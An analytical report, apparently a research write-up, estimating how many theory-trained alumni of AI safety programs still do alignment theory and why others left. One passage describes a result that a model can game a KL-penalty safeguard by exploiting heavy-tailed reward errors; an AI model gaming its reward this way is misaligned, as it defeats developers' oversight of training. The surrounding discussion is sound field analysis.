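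Not every academic returned to academia. Kirchner moved from neuroscience to Anthropic and credits the fellowship with helping him make the change. Clarke left biomedical research, but his employer after the fellowship is unclear.

Academics who lose interest in AI safety are particularly easy to miss. A philosophy professor who spends one summer on alignment and never returns to it keeps the same title, whereas an independent researcher who gives up usually has to find a different job, which may eventually appear on a public profile. Counting everyone at a university as still in the field would therefore overstate how many PIBBSS alumni stayed, but excluding everyone whose main subject is something else would leave out people like Weil. Recent publications are a better guide than job titles, although a theorist's publications may be two or three years behind their current work.

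## How many alumni still do theory?

Public sources show what 15 alumni were doing in 2025 or 2026. All of them trained before 2025 and did theoretical work during their program or soon after it. Five (33%) still do theoretical alignment research. Two more do theory-adjacent research, and including them raises the share to 47%. Both percentages are probably too high for theory-trained alumni as a whole, because people who stay in theory are easier to find than people who leave it.

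Several of the 15 can be found only by looking for program alumni among employers' researchers. This is feasible because few organisations pay for alignment theory.

### Who pays for theory?

Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), funded by Coefficient Giving, is the closest thing to a census of the field. It sorts technical safety research into agendas and estimates how many full-time researchers most of them have. It counts nine agendas as theory. The estimates for eight of these add up to between 14 and 73 people, but this overstates the total because some researchers appear under more than one agenda. The review gives no estimate for the ninth, agent foundations, but lists at least eight names. By comparison, it estimates that 100 to 200 people work on reverse-engineering neural networks, one branch of interpretability.

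MIRI employed an agent-foundations team until 2024. It considered turning the team into an independent group under its own legal umbrella, but decided to part ways with it (MIRI, 2024). By the end of 2025, MIRI had one team for communications and another for governance, and supported only "a small amount of in-house technical alignment research" (MIRI, 2025). In May 2026, MIRI's *Team* listed 26 people, four of them with the title "Research" or "Researcher". Arb associates two of the four with theory: Sam Eisenstat with agent foundations, and Max Harms with formal predictions about how powerful AI systems would behave. It is unclear what the other two work on, or whether any of the four attended a training program. The MATS alumni at MIRI, Peter Barnett and Naci Cankaya, work on governance.

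The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is now a clearer example of a theory employer. In August 2025 it had five full-time researchers, including Wilson Wu, who had been a MATS fellow the previous summer and had worked on proofs about small neural networks. According to MATS's *Alignment Research Center (ARC)*, Wu was still there in 2026, and Paul Christiano, who founded ARC in 2021, was its executive director.

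ARC is trying to predict what neural networks will output more efficiently than by running them on random inputs. To take a very simple case, imagine a single artificial neuron that doubles its input and replaces any negative result with zero. If the inputs follow a standard normal distribution, its average output is

2 / √(2π) ≈ 0.80.

This follows directly from how the neuron works. Testing random inputs instead would take about 13,600 of them to reduce the typical error to 0.01. Large networks have no such simple formula, so ARC looks for algorithms that estimate the answer from a network's structure, and for counterexamples to those it has already proposed. A few of its projects include experiments, but most are mainly theoretical.

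ARC also recruits through MATS. It asks for fellows who might be interested in joining full-time by September 2027, so a larger share of fellows could stay in theory in cohorts where a job like this is available.

Vanessa Kosoy's group is smaller. Arb estimated that three people, including Kosoy, worked full-time on her agenda. Her MATS streams had an estimated six fellows, so most of them must be doing something else, although some could be doing theory elsewhere.

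Both leaders of Dovetail are program alumni. Alex Altair was a MATS fellow and led a project at AI Safety Camp. Alfred Harwood has a doctorate in physics and became interested in agent foundations after joining the camp in January 2024, according to Dovetail's *Contributors*. One member of Altair's camp project went on to Dovetail's first fellowship, and this was probably Harwood. By the time Dovetail advertised its 2025 fellowship, Harwood was running the group with Altair.

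Most of the others at Dovetail are temporary fellows who are still in training, so it is too early to count them as having stayed. Dovetail also doesn't reserve places for alumni of other programs. In a notice circulated by the Oxford Mathematical Institute (2026) in April 2026, Dovetail invited strong mathematicians to apply whether or not they had experience in AI safety.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) mostly does empirical work but supports some theory. Arb links it to the "asymptotic guarantees" agenda, which had an estimated 5 to 10 full-time researchers. They try to prove that a safety method would work given enough resources, such as training time and good human data. Arb lists Martín Soto under this agenda. He is presumably the PIBBSS fellow who worked on updateless decision theory in 2023, in which case he stayed in theory after changing subject.

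Alumni who do theory at universities are the hardest to count. The clearest theory group is the Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab at Carnegie Mellon University, which studies the decision theory and game theory of AI agents that have to cooperate. The Cooperative AI Foundation gave Vincent Conitzer a $500,000 grant, covering 2021 to 2025, to establish it. The grant period has ended, and it is unclear how many researchers the lab now has or whether any of them came from a training program. Other academics may do some alignment theory as part of a much broader job.

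### Timaeus and Simplex

Timaeus and Simplex are nonprofits that started from mathematical theories but now mostly test them on neural networks. Counting their researchers as theorists therefore noticeably raises the share of alumni who still do theory.

Timaeus grew out of a burst of interest in singular learning theory in 2023. That summer Berkeley hosted a conference on the theory and its relevance to alignment, and Timaeus planned further events in Melbourne and Oxford for the autumn. Jesse Hoogland, its executive director, is a MATS alumnus, although his stream is unclear. Early research at Timaeus involved Hoogland, two research assistants, a group at the University of Melbourne and some independent researchers.

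Much of that research used the quantity λ, which also appears in the formula for free energy. It describes how quickly the set of good parameter settings shrinks as the maximum allowed error, ε, gets smaller. If a model has one parameter, w, and its error is w², the settings with an error below ε form a range whose width is proportional to ε^(1/2), so λ is 1/2. If the error is w⁴, the width is proportional to ε^(1/4), and λ is 1/4. Making ε 10,000 times smaller shrinks the range 100-fold in the first case but only 10-fold in the second. The second model is simpler in the sense that more of its settings work almost equally well.

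Researchers can estimate a local version of λ during a network's training and look for changes that coincide with new structure forming. Timaeus did not expect all structure to form in distinct stages, but early results persuaded it that enough would to make the approach worthwhile.

Singular learning theory is still important at Timaeus, but much of the work is now experimental. In January 2026 Timaeus was hiring engineers to scale its experiments up to models with around 100 billion parameters. Applicants for its research and engineering jobs did not need in-depth knowledge of the theory. Timaeus is therefore best described as "theory-adjacent", even if some people there spend their time on proofs.

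Einar Urdshals, who has a doctorate in theoretical physics, moved in the same direction. His research on interpretability and agent foundations grew out of AI Safety Camp, according to ERA's *Our Fellows*. At ERA, another AI safety fellowship, he used singular learning theory to study neural networks. In July 2026, the Hugging Face page *Timaeus*, where the organisation of that name shares its models, showed a user called "urdshals" uploading language models trained by reinforcement learning. The user is very probably Urdshals, but the page doesn't establish whether Timaeus employs him.

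Simplex began with computational mechanics, a branch of physics about predicting random processes. Filan (2024), in *Adam Shai and Paul Riechers on Computational Mechanics*, interviewed Simplex's two founders when the organization was still new. Shai had spent more than a decade in neuroscience, and Riechers had been a research fellow in physics for five years. Both now mentor at MATS, but mentoring doesn't show whether either was ever a fellow in a training program, so the counts below exclude them.

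In a funding proposal on Manifund, a site where donors can fund individual projects, Simplex applied this physics to how language models learn from a prompt. For example, suppose someone secretly picks one of two coins and keeps tossing it. One coin lands heads 90% of the time and the other 50%. An observer who starts out undecided should be 64% confident that it is the biased coin after one head, and 85% confident after three in a row. Earlier theoretical work led by Riechers describes how an observer converges on the right answer in this way. Simplex expected the same mathematics to apply to a language model working out what kind of text it is reading.

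This work is also theory-adjacent. Arb classifies both Simplex and Timaeus as "white-box safety" (research on the insides of models) rather than theory.

Both organisations have had substantial backing. Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* lists a $1,557,000 grant for Timaeus's operating expenses. Simplex is the Astera Institute's largest AI safety effort, according to Astera's *AI Safety*. The exact size of the two organisations is less clear, though Simplex called itself "a small team" in July 2025.

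| Employer | Research staff | Known program alumni | Kind of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | Up to 4 outside governance (May 2026) | None | At least partly theory |
| ARC | 5 full-time (August 2025) | Wilson Wu (MATS) | Theory |
| Kosoy's group | About 3 (2025) | None | Theory |
| Dovetail | 2 leaders, plus temporary fellows (2025) | Alex Altair (MATS), Alfred Harwood (AI Safety Camp) | Theory |
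| AISI and others, asymptotic guarantees | 5–10 (2025) | Probably Martín Soto (PIBBSS) | Theory |
| Carnegie Mellon cooperative AI lab | Unclear | Unclear | Mostly theory |
| Timaeus | Unclear | Jesse Hoogland (MATS), probably Einar Urdshals (AI Safety Camp, ERA) | Theory-adjacent |
| Simplex | "Small team" (July 2025) | None confirmed | Theory-adjacent |

"None" in the table means that no link to a program is public. Someone who attended one may simply not mention it.

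### Grants to independent theorists

Theorists outside these organisations mostly depend on grants. After MIRI's agent-foundations team left, supporters set up AFFINE (which later ran the 2026 seminar), partly to give the researchers a new home. They applied to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which makes grants to projects on AI risk, but received relatively little. A commenter on MIRI's announcement who had been involved said the researchers still seemed likely to apply for funding separately.

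Abram Demski had been on that team. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, he wrote that he expected to continue working on agent foundations, and he set up a page where readers could pay for his work directly. He didn't think it would become his main income, but he liked the idea of not having to justify his research regularly in grant applications. Eisenstat had a grant before he appeared on MIRI's 2026 staff list. Longterm Wiki, an online database, records $103,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2024 for "Eisenstat Research Directions". Both men were established theorists, so their funding is weak evidence of what a recent fellow could get.

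The clearest recent example of a grant to program alumni is Dovetail's 2025 grant from the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. An earlier grant from the Long-Term Future Fund also funded work at Dovetail that year. Nobody seems to have matched the recipients of the Long-Term Future Fund, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Manifund against lists of program alumni, so there is no reliable count of independent theorists with grants in 2025 and 2026.

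Most of the large new funding has gone through institutions. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* announced the first awards from the Alignment Project, which has raised £27 million from governments, companies and charities. The Alignment Project received more than 800 applications and chose 60, in fields including mathematics, learning theory and economics. One project, led by economists at Yale and MIT, uses the economics of incentives and information to study how to control advanced AI.

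Some of these projects may employ program alumni, but the three AISI describes are led by established professors or a large nonprofit. AISI planned to open another round in summer 2026, but AISI's *The Alignment Project* describes a similar program in 2026 as unlikely. A theorist just out of a fellowship probably can't rely on AISI's program.

### The strict and broad counts

The 15 people in the count did theoretical work during a program or in their first known job afterwards. They all trained before 2025, and there is public evidence of what they worked on in 2025 or 2026.

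| Recent work | Alumni | Number | Strict count | Broad count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | Altair, Gillen, Harwood, Soto, Wu | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| Theory-adjacent | Bushnaq, Urdshals | 2 | No | Yes |
| Empirical safety | Griffin, Hebbar, Kwa, Lucassen, Treutlein | 5 | No | No |
| Policy | Barnett, Larsen, Matolcsi | 3 | No | No |
| **Total** | | **15** | **5 (33%)** | **7 (47%)** |

Jeremy Gillen counts as a theorist even though his employer is unclear, because theory retention depends on the work, not on who pays for it. Arb lists him under corrigibility, the study of AI systems that let people correct them. It lists Avery Griffin and Johannes Treutlein under unlearning, which means removing particular knowledge or skills from a trained model. Griffin had studied modularity with Lucius Bushnaq at AI Safety Camp, and Treutlein had written about self-fulfilling predictions.

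A few doubtful cases could change the result considerably. Wu's project at MATS was theory-adjacent, and he is counted only because he then joined ARC. Without him, the strict figure falls to 4 of 14 (29%). If Vivek Hebbar is counted as a theorist for his conceptual writing, it rises to 6 of 15 (40%).

The count also leaves out four people for whom the only recent evidence is a short mentoring post or a part-time project at AI Safety Camp. Linda Linsefors and Mateusz Bagiński mentored at a theory seminar, and Sohaib Imran and Benjamin Kolb led projects closer to experiments. Including them would give 7 of 19 (37%) on the strict count and 11 of 19 (58%) on the broad one.

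Most of these choices matter less than how the people were found. Of the seven MATS alumni traced in detail earlier, only Gillen (14%) was still doing theory. The other four who stayed in theory are at Dovetail or ARC, or on a list of people working on a theory agenda. A search of theory employers is bound to find people who stayed, and no one has done a matching search of banks, software companies and schools for people who left.

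Counting publications would have missed some alumni who still do theory, though. In *Report and retrospective on the Dovetail fellowship*, Altair wrote that he had not produced a result in three years of research. He clearly still does theory, but he is visible mainly because he runs a group.

### Small samples and missing people

Even if the 15 were a random sample, the true rate could be far from 33%. A standard way to work out the range is the Wilson interval. If a share p of n people stayed, the 95% interval runs between

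[ p + z²/(2n) ± z √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²) ) ] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

If a small fellowship traced all five members of one cohort and found three still in theory, it could truthfully report 60% retention. But the formula gives a range of roughly 23% to 88% for how many similar fellows usually stay, so most might leave or nearly all might stay.

For the 15 alumni, the intervals, which account only for chance variation, are 15% to 58% on the strict count and 25% to 70% on the broad one.

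The people who can't be traced add more uncertainty. The early MATS theory streams had an estimated 27 fellows. About 13 PIBBSS fellows from 2022 to 2024 worked on agent foundations or other alignment theory, Refine had five participants, and the AI Safety Camp teams described earlier had about 25 members. That makes roughly 70 people. A few of them appear twice or trained in 2025, and some of the 15 come from outside these groups, so 70 is only a rough size for the whole population. It would leave about 55 people not traced. If a share r of them still do theory,

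theory retention = (5 + 55r) / 70 on the strict count.

The broad count replaces the 5 with a 7, and r then includes theory-adjacent work.

| Share of untraced alumni who stayed (r) | Strict theory retention | Broad theory retention |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 10% |
| 10% | 15% | 18% |
| 25% | 27% | 30% |
| The same as traced alumni | 33% | 47% |
| All | 86% | 89% |

The bottom row is not believable. It would require about 60 alumni to be working on theory. Arb's highest estimate for eight of the nine theory agendas is 73 people, and that includes established researchers such as Kosoy, Demski and Christiano. The top row is also unlikely, because some of the 55 are probably still working on theory they haven't published.

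The untraced alumni have probably stayed in theory less often than the traced ones, because theory is a small field whose members tend to know one another and post their work online. If between 5% and 30% of the untraced alumni still do theory, strict retention is between 11% and 31%. Theory-adjacent work is harder to spot, since it can look like ordinary interpretability, so the share for the broad count might be 10% to 40%, which would put broad retention between 18% and 41%. These shares are guesses, but strict retention above half would require most of the untraced alumni to be doing theory that almost nobody can see.

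## Why do theory-trained researchers change direction?

Alumni who have explained why they moved away from theory mostly say that they weren't making progress or doubted theory would be ready in time. Insecure funding probably also led some people to leave. Higher salaries at frontier labs are a weaker explanation, at least for the early MATS theorists, because none of the seven whose careers are known had gone to a lab.

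Few people have given their reasons publicly. The most detailed accounts come from one team at MIRI. The 2024 MATS survey was anonymous, so it is rarely clear whether a respondent had trained in theory.

### A year with little feedback

*Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (Bird Concept, Kwa and Raemon, 2023) is an online conversation in which Kwa explained why he was leaving MIRI. He started there in September 2022 on a small team with Vivek Hebbar and Peter Barnett, which Nate Soares loosely mentored. They first studied the "sharp left turn", a hypothetical point at which an AI's abilities grow so fast that the methods keeping it aligned stop working. Later they tried to understand how an idealised goal-directed mind would think.

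Kwa said they usually picked a problem, found it was intractable or irrelevant, and dropped it within days or months. He felt they learned very little from these failures. He went part-time around March 2023 and left in September to look for projects with better feedback. Interpretability and control excited him most. MIRI did not announce its turn away from research until the following January, so Kwa seems to have left by choice and not because his job disappeared.

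One of Kwa's next projects provided the feedback he had been missing. It was a July 2024 benchmark made of small neural networks with known internal mechanisms. The research nonprofit FAR.AI lists it among his publications on its page *Thomas Kwa*. Researchers can check an interpretability method's results against the known mechanisms, but they have no correct answer to check a definition of agency against.

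Kwa didn't give up theory completely. The page also lists a paper on heavy-tailed scoring errors, the subject of his 2023 proofs. According to the paper, these errors can make a common safeguard in chatbot training fail. The safeguard penalises a model for drifting too far from its original behaviour, and developers measure the drift with KL divergence.

For a simple case, suppose the original model gives answers with a scoring error above M with probability 1/M². A new model behaves like the original most of the time, but deliberately gives one of these answers with probability 1/√M. Then

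extra reward ≈ √M or more, and KL divergence ≤ (2 log M)/√M.

If M is a million, the model gains about 1,000 points of reward with a KL divergence below 0.03. Its answers are no better, because the extra points come from errors. The result is theoretical, but it concerns a method that engineers already use.

Kwa's teammates drew different conclusions from the same project. Jeremy Gillen, who joined in May 2023, said he had learned more there in a few months than at any other time in his life, though he agreed that the team had not solved any part of alignment. In a typical piece of work, he wanted to describe an agent that could improve its beliefs without changing what its goal meant. He gave the agent a Bayes net, which represents the world as variables with probabilistic links between them. The agent could replace part of the net with a more detailed version without affecting its goal.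 Then Barnett noticed that the agent couldn't plan to gather evidence. To fix this, they had to let it model its own future planning, which caused further problems.

Gillen got feedback when a model failed on a concrete example, but a researcher can't tell from such a failure how close they are to making AI safe. He planned to try similar problems to test whether he was good at this kind of research, partly so he would know when to give up. He was still publishing theory in 2025.

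Hebbar was also still excited about his research, and thought he was more comfortable than Kwa with problems that weren't precisely defined, but he had moved to Redwood by 2025. The end of the research at MIRI may explain the move better than frustration with theory does, but this is a guess.

Some of the team's difficulties had little to do with theory. Soares talked to them for about four hours a day, but only in one week out of six. He kept many of his ideas to himself because he thought they might help people build more powerful AI. Gillen estimated that communication problems had roughly halved the project's speed, and Barnett thought the team had often lost months on work that Soares didn't consider promising. With a more available mentor, some of them might have stayed in theory longer.

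Kwa also argued more generally for experiments. In the 1940s and 1950s, the mathematician John von Neumann worked out from first principles that organisms must pass on hereditary information in digital form, but scientists needed X-ray images of crystals to discover the structure of DNA. Kwa thought research on intelligence might also need experiments, though he later added that a commenter had supplied important context. Others point out that scientists such as Darwin and Faraday explored their subjects for years without a clear goal and laid the groundwork for later theories.

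Alex Altair, who has stayed in agent foundations, accepts that it is a "harder type of research". He writes in *Agent foundations* that researchers are still working out which mathematical objects to study, and that conversations tend to be awkward when people ask these researchers what experiments they plan. Critics say the field has repeatedly failed to make testable predictions about real AI systems, so they see little reason to think its idealised models are relevant.

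### MIRI's change of strategy

MIRI made agent foundations its main focus in 2013 and moved to more engineering-heavy research in 2017. By the end of 2020, its leaders thought the newer research had largely failed. In its January 2024 strategy update, MIRI put policy and communications ahead of research. It thought alignment researchers were "very unlikely" to make progress fast enough to prevent human extinction. Politicians and the public had also taken warnings about AI more seriously in 2023 than MIRI expected, so it hoped to help bring about an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI.

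In a poll in autumn 2023, the median estimate among MIRI researchers was that artificial general intelligence would arrive in nine years. If a newcomer needs five years to become a good theorist, that leaves about four years to produce something useful. Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, were more pessimistic. They believed that humans should find ways to enhance their intelligence before trying to solve alignment.

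Lisa Thiergart, a former MATS fellow then at MIRI, disagreed with the new priorities. She thought research was MIRI's main strength in the longer term and wanted more technical work that could support regulation. She suggested that MIRI could use its experience in agent foundations to develop theoretical frameworks for that work, which could have let theorists move towards policy while still doing theory.

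In January 2024, MIRI planned to expand its research team. In April it was still supporting "various technical research programs", according to its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024). But in June MIRI announced that the agent-foundations team would leave at the end of the month. Soares and Yudkowsky, who had set up and sponsored the team, had become increasingly pessimistic about whether its kind of work would produce significant results in time.

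Some readers of MIRI's June newsletter found the decision hard to understand, because researchers would presumably need to use a pause in AI development to solve alignment. One argued that the goal should be to maximise

years of delay × useful insights per year.

By this measure, a ten-year pause achieves nothing if nobody does the research. A MIRI staff member replied that the leaders didn't have "enough aggregate hope" in agent foundations to keep supporting it, but personally thought its existence was good on balance. In a later discussion of MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, an employee called the team "a slam dunk at the time" and praised its research. So at least some people at MIRI valued the team's work even though the organisation had stopped funding it.

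Some people who agree with MIRI that its own research was unlikely to succeed are more hopeful about two other areas of theory, singular learning theory and computational mechanics, which are the basis for research at Timaeus and Simplex respectively.

The change removed an employer that would hire young theorists almost straight from MATS. Barnett had a master's degree in physics but, according to Kwa, nobody else on their team had more than a year and a half of research experience. In 2026 MIRI offered newcomers an eight-week fellowship in technical governance, partly to find full-time staff. A mathematician who wants to work at MIRI now has a much clearer route into governance than into theory.

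The change also disrupted the work of established theorists. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, Abram Demski wrote that he lost much of his research time in the first half of 2024 to discussions about the team's future, and later to grant applications and job hunting.

### Grants, salaries and frontier labs

One respondent to the 2024 MATS survey had been applying for AI safety jobs for years and had found short-term grants "too stressful". Another had found independent research "incredibly grueling and lonesome". Neither said whether they did theory, but theorists are probably more exposed to these problems because so few organisations employ them. Among all respondents, 39% said job recommendations would help them and 46% wanted more connections to collaborators.

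Pay alone may matter less, since 30% of alumni said they would have done MATS without a stipend. But most people would find it much easier to go unpaid for a summer than for several years.

The Alignment of Complex Systems group in Prague is a clearer example of how funding affects theoretical research. Its subjects include agents made up of other agents. In an online discussion in 2026, one of its researchers said the group had struggled to raise money and keep people between 2023 and 2025. In early 2023 the group had discussed ways to make language models better at acting on their own, but decided not to publish them because they could have sped up AI development. The researcher thought pursuing these ideas might have made the people involved richer and better known. The group's funding increased in 2026, and the group has grown fairly fast since, which suggests that a lack of money had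 been holding it back.

Other people worry that fellows are too keen on frontier labs, which took the top three places in the winter 2023–24 cohort's career-fair survey. A critic who worked in AI policy doubted that most fellows could do the most good there. He pointed out that MATS chooses both the mentors and the fellows, so it could change what fellows want by choosing differently. He also suspected that some fellows picked their research topics because they wanted to work at a lab.

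Ryan Kidd of MATS replied that most fellows in that cohort were working on subjects in which labs had world-leading teams. He accepted that money and status probably motivated some of them. But mentors had rated each fellow's commitment to reducing AI risk, and the median score was 8 out of 10. Another critic objected that many of the mentors worked at labs.

Kidd then compared the mentors' ratings of their fellows' commitment, which averaged 7.3 among mentors at labs and 8.0 among the others. He suggested that the lab mentors were stricter or that more of their fellows lacked commitment, and thought both were probably true. The critic thought the second explanation was much more likely. If only one mentor rated each fellow, the scores can't distinguish between the two explanations.

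Neel Nanda, who works at Google DeepMind and acknowledged his bias, defended the fellows' preferences. He argued that labs are good places for junior researchers to learn engineering, and that some alignment research requires direct access to the most advanced models. He was also sceptical of inexperienced people starting organisations. Funding is also an obstacle for founders. One commenter thought a team of three could raise $300,000 fairly easily, enough for about nine months, but Kidd knew of many alumni who had struggled to get funding.

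Nanda's argument is more convincing for experimentalists than for theorists. A theorist doesn't need an advanced model to prove a theorem, so a theorist who joins a lab for access to models has probably already decided to do experiments. The early MATS theorists mostly moved to nonprofits and government, which may pay less than labs but can offer steadier income than a series of short grants.

### Doubts about when theory will be useful

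Some people stop doing theory because they think other research has to come first. One respondent to the MATS survey was trying to break neural networks down into meaningful parts, so that interpretability could "get started properly". They believed that good interpretability would make proper research on agent foundations possible, which would in turn allow proper research on alignment.

Kwa was more doubtful. He thought agent foundations was progressing too slowly, and guessed that alignment could succeed without theory getting ahead of practical knowledge about machine learning. If he and the survey respondent both left theory for interpretability, they would look the same in a count of theorists. But the respondent would have a good reason to return if interpretability succeeded.

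There is also a case for doing theory first. Researchers might find a pattern of activity in a network that appears whenever the model deceives someone, but the same pattern might also appear when the model is only processing text about other people's lies. To tell these cases apart, researchers need a good idea of what deception is. They likewise need a good idea of what a goal is to identify goals in a network. Theory and interpretability may therefore have to develop together, which would be a reason for some people to stay in each field.

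Some researchers doubt that theory that ignores the details of today's language models will apply to the first dangerous AI systems. Defenders of this theory reply that it is deliberately general because they are not sure those systems will resemble current ones. A theorist who becomes convinced that the systems will be similar has a good reason to move to experiments.

Beliefs about timing can also lead people to policy. In September 2023, Barnett was deciding whether the technical problem was too hard and he should "just do communications and politics instead". He went on to work in technical governance. He thought if MIRI's view of alignment was right, its kind of theory might be almost the only technical research that helped. So someone can believe theory is important and still leave because they don't expect it to succeed.

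AI systems' growing skill at mathematics could be another reason to leave, since a young theorist might not want to spend years learning to prove theorems that an AI could soon prove. No former fellow appears to have given this reason publicly. AI's progress could also be a reason to stay. When MIRI decided to part with its theorists, one supporter drafted an open letter arguing that the field should be ready for a period when AI could assist with the research. Someone would still have to choose the definitions and judge whether the theorems were relevant.

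### Wentworth's explanation

John Wentworth, who mentored some of the early MATS theorists, gives a less flattering explanation in *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024). He thinks most alignment researchers work on problems they can make progress on, whether or not those problems are the important ones. He compares them to a drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because that is where he can see.

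Wentworth imagines two newcomers, Alice and Bob, who join a program such as MATS or AI Safety Camp. Alice works on how to get an AI to reveal what it knows when nobody can easily check its answers. After a few months she correctly realises that she is getting nowhere, and moves into technical governance. Bob works on something easier, a method in which AI systems debate each other. He gets small but tangible results, so he keeps going and funders keep supporting him.

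If people working on hard problems leave at a higher rate, a field could change substantially even if nobody changes their mind about which problems are important. Suppose 50 newcomers start on hard problems and 50 on easier ones. If 60% of the first group and 30% of the second leave each year, after two years 8 people remain in the first group and about 25 in the second. The share working on hard problems has fallen from a half to about a quarter.

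Wentworth thinks frontier labs are selective in a similar way. A lab head who wants to build powerful AI quickly will tend to adopt whichever safety expert's views are easiest to reconcile with that plan.

He also thinks people "flinch away" from hard problems. A third newcomer, Carol, briefly sees the central difficulty, can't think of a way to start, and turns to something easier. She then justifies the switch, for example by reasoning that the easier work will help with near-term AI systems, which can solve the harder problems later.

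The story of Alice and Bob fits the known careers fairly well. Barnett, like Alice, moved from a very hard problem to technical governance. Kwa was open about leaving because he wanted problems he could make progress on. But he is a poor example of flinching, because he spent a year on the hard problems first. Wentworth might call Kwa's reasons rationalisations, but if any reason a researcher gives can be dismissed that way, it is hard to see what could count against the theory.

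Wentworth mainly blames recruitment. He thinks student groups in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible, have brought in too many ordinary science students who lack the skill to make progress on hard problems. He wants people at roughly the level of a physics PhD, and doubts that training can replace years of technical study. He would also like them to form a community mostly separate from the rest of the field, like the one at the ILIAD theory conference.

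If Wentworth is right, programs that train beginners in theory will mostly produce people who leave it. Wentworth himself is an exception, with only an undergraduate degree, and so is David Matolcsi, who was doing a mathematics doctorate when he worked at ARC but still left for policy. A later reviewer of the essay thought Wentworth was wrong about the technical backgrounds of MATS fellows. In the 2024 MATS survey, 20% of respondents had a doctorate and another 40% had a master's degree, but the survey did not measure the kind of skill Wentworth meant.

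The strongest objection is that researchers may be right to choose tractable problems. Wentworth acknowledges that his selection model would work the same way if the easy problems were the important ones. He largely assumes they aren't, and refers readers elsewhere for the argument. Some critics compare him to the language researchers who insisted that neural networks weren't learning real meaning, while the networks kept getting better at using language.

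Another objection is that physicists may do well partly because they can usually test their theories against experiments. String theory has attracted excellent physicists, but they still disagree about whether it is worth pursuing, because experiments haven't settled it. Better recruits might therefore lack feedback, as Kwa did.

Even people connected with ILIAD were divided. Vanessa Kosoy liked the essay, but Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who helped organise the conference, thought it silly to dismiss most of the field, and considered research on supervising advanced AI, for example, vitally important. Leo Gao, another researcher, pointed out that most work in many fields is poor and a few people make progress anyway. Wentworth's selection effect is therefore less worrying if enough capable people remain, but agent foundations is so small that losing two or three would matter.

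### Trying theory and leaving

Some fellows may have joined a theory stream mainly to find out whether the work suited them. If they decide after a few months that they can do more good elsewhere, as Thomas Larsen apparently did, the program may have helped them even though their leaving lowers theory retention.

Kwa took a job at MIRI because he was impressed by Hebbar and hoped that Hebbar's collaboration with Soares might lead to something exceptional, though he knew the chances were low. If ten people make bets like this and each has a 10% chance of success, about nine should eventually move on. Having only 10% stay in theory might then be a reasonable result, provided that the one success is valuable enough.

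However, it is hard to tell whether the outcome of a short trial reflects someone's suitability or just the quality of the trial. Barnett felt that his team took until about June 2023, nine months after starting, to understand what Soares wanted. A fellow who quits theory at the end of a three-month program might have enjoyed it with more time or a different mentor.

One respondent to the MATS survey said the program had made them feel they had no place in AI safety, but wondered if this might be a useful realisation. Another was going into technical research because of MATS and wasn't sure this was a good thing. So a program can push people towards research that doesn't suit them or help them avoid it.

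### Could more theorists stay?

In *What's next for the field of Agent Foundations?*, three researchers discuss how they would strengthen the field, including what they would do with two staff and $500,000. One idea is a "Reverse MATS", in which a junior person who knows the alignment literature works for an experienced researcher in a subject such as information theory or complexity science. The junior person could point out familiar mistakes, such as assuming that a trained model will have exactly the goal its developers rewarded, while the senior person would provide the research experience that Kwa's team lacked.

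Another of the three thought the field should concentrate on explaining its problems to senior academics and bringing them together, with junior researchers in a less central role. The three didn't expect money to persuade many academics. They thought academics would need to see an interesting problem that their own methods might solve, care about alignment, and accept that language models are important. They expected that many would not meet all of these conditions. The three also discussed a course on agent foundations.

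The researchers wanted funders to support a wide range of very specific projects. One argued that small groups often make scientific progress over long periods in ways that outsiders can't easily see. A group might solve three parts of a problem but have nothing it can use until it solves the fourth. Until then, it looks much like a group that is getting nowhere, and six-month grants make it difficult to wait and see. The researcher acknowledged that some groups claiming deep expertise are frauds or mistaken.

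A commenter suggested that agent foundations should be more like climate science. Many climate scientists choose their field because they want to reduce the harm from climate change, but on most days they try to understand the climate. Theorists could likewise study agency for its own sake and only occasionally check whether the work was likely to help with alignment. This might have suited Gillen better than Kwa, who said that the lack of concrete problems made the work less fun.

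These proposals could reduce the pressure on young theorists, particularly if a senior academic could pay them for several years. They would do less for people who, like MIRI's leaders, left because they believed there wasn't enough time for theory to work.
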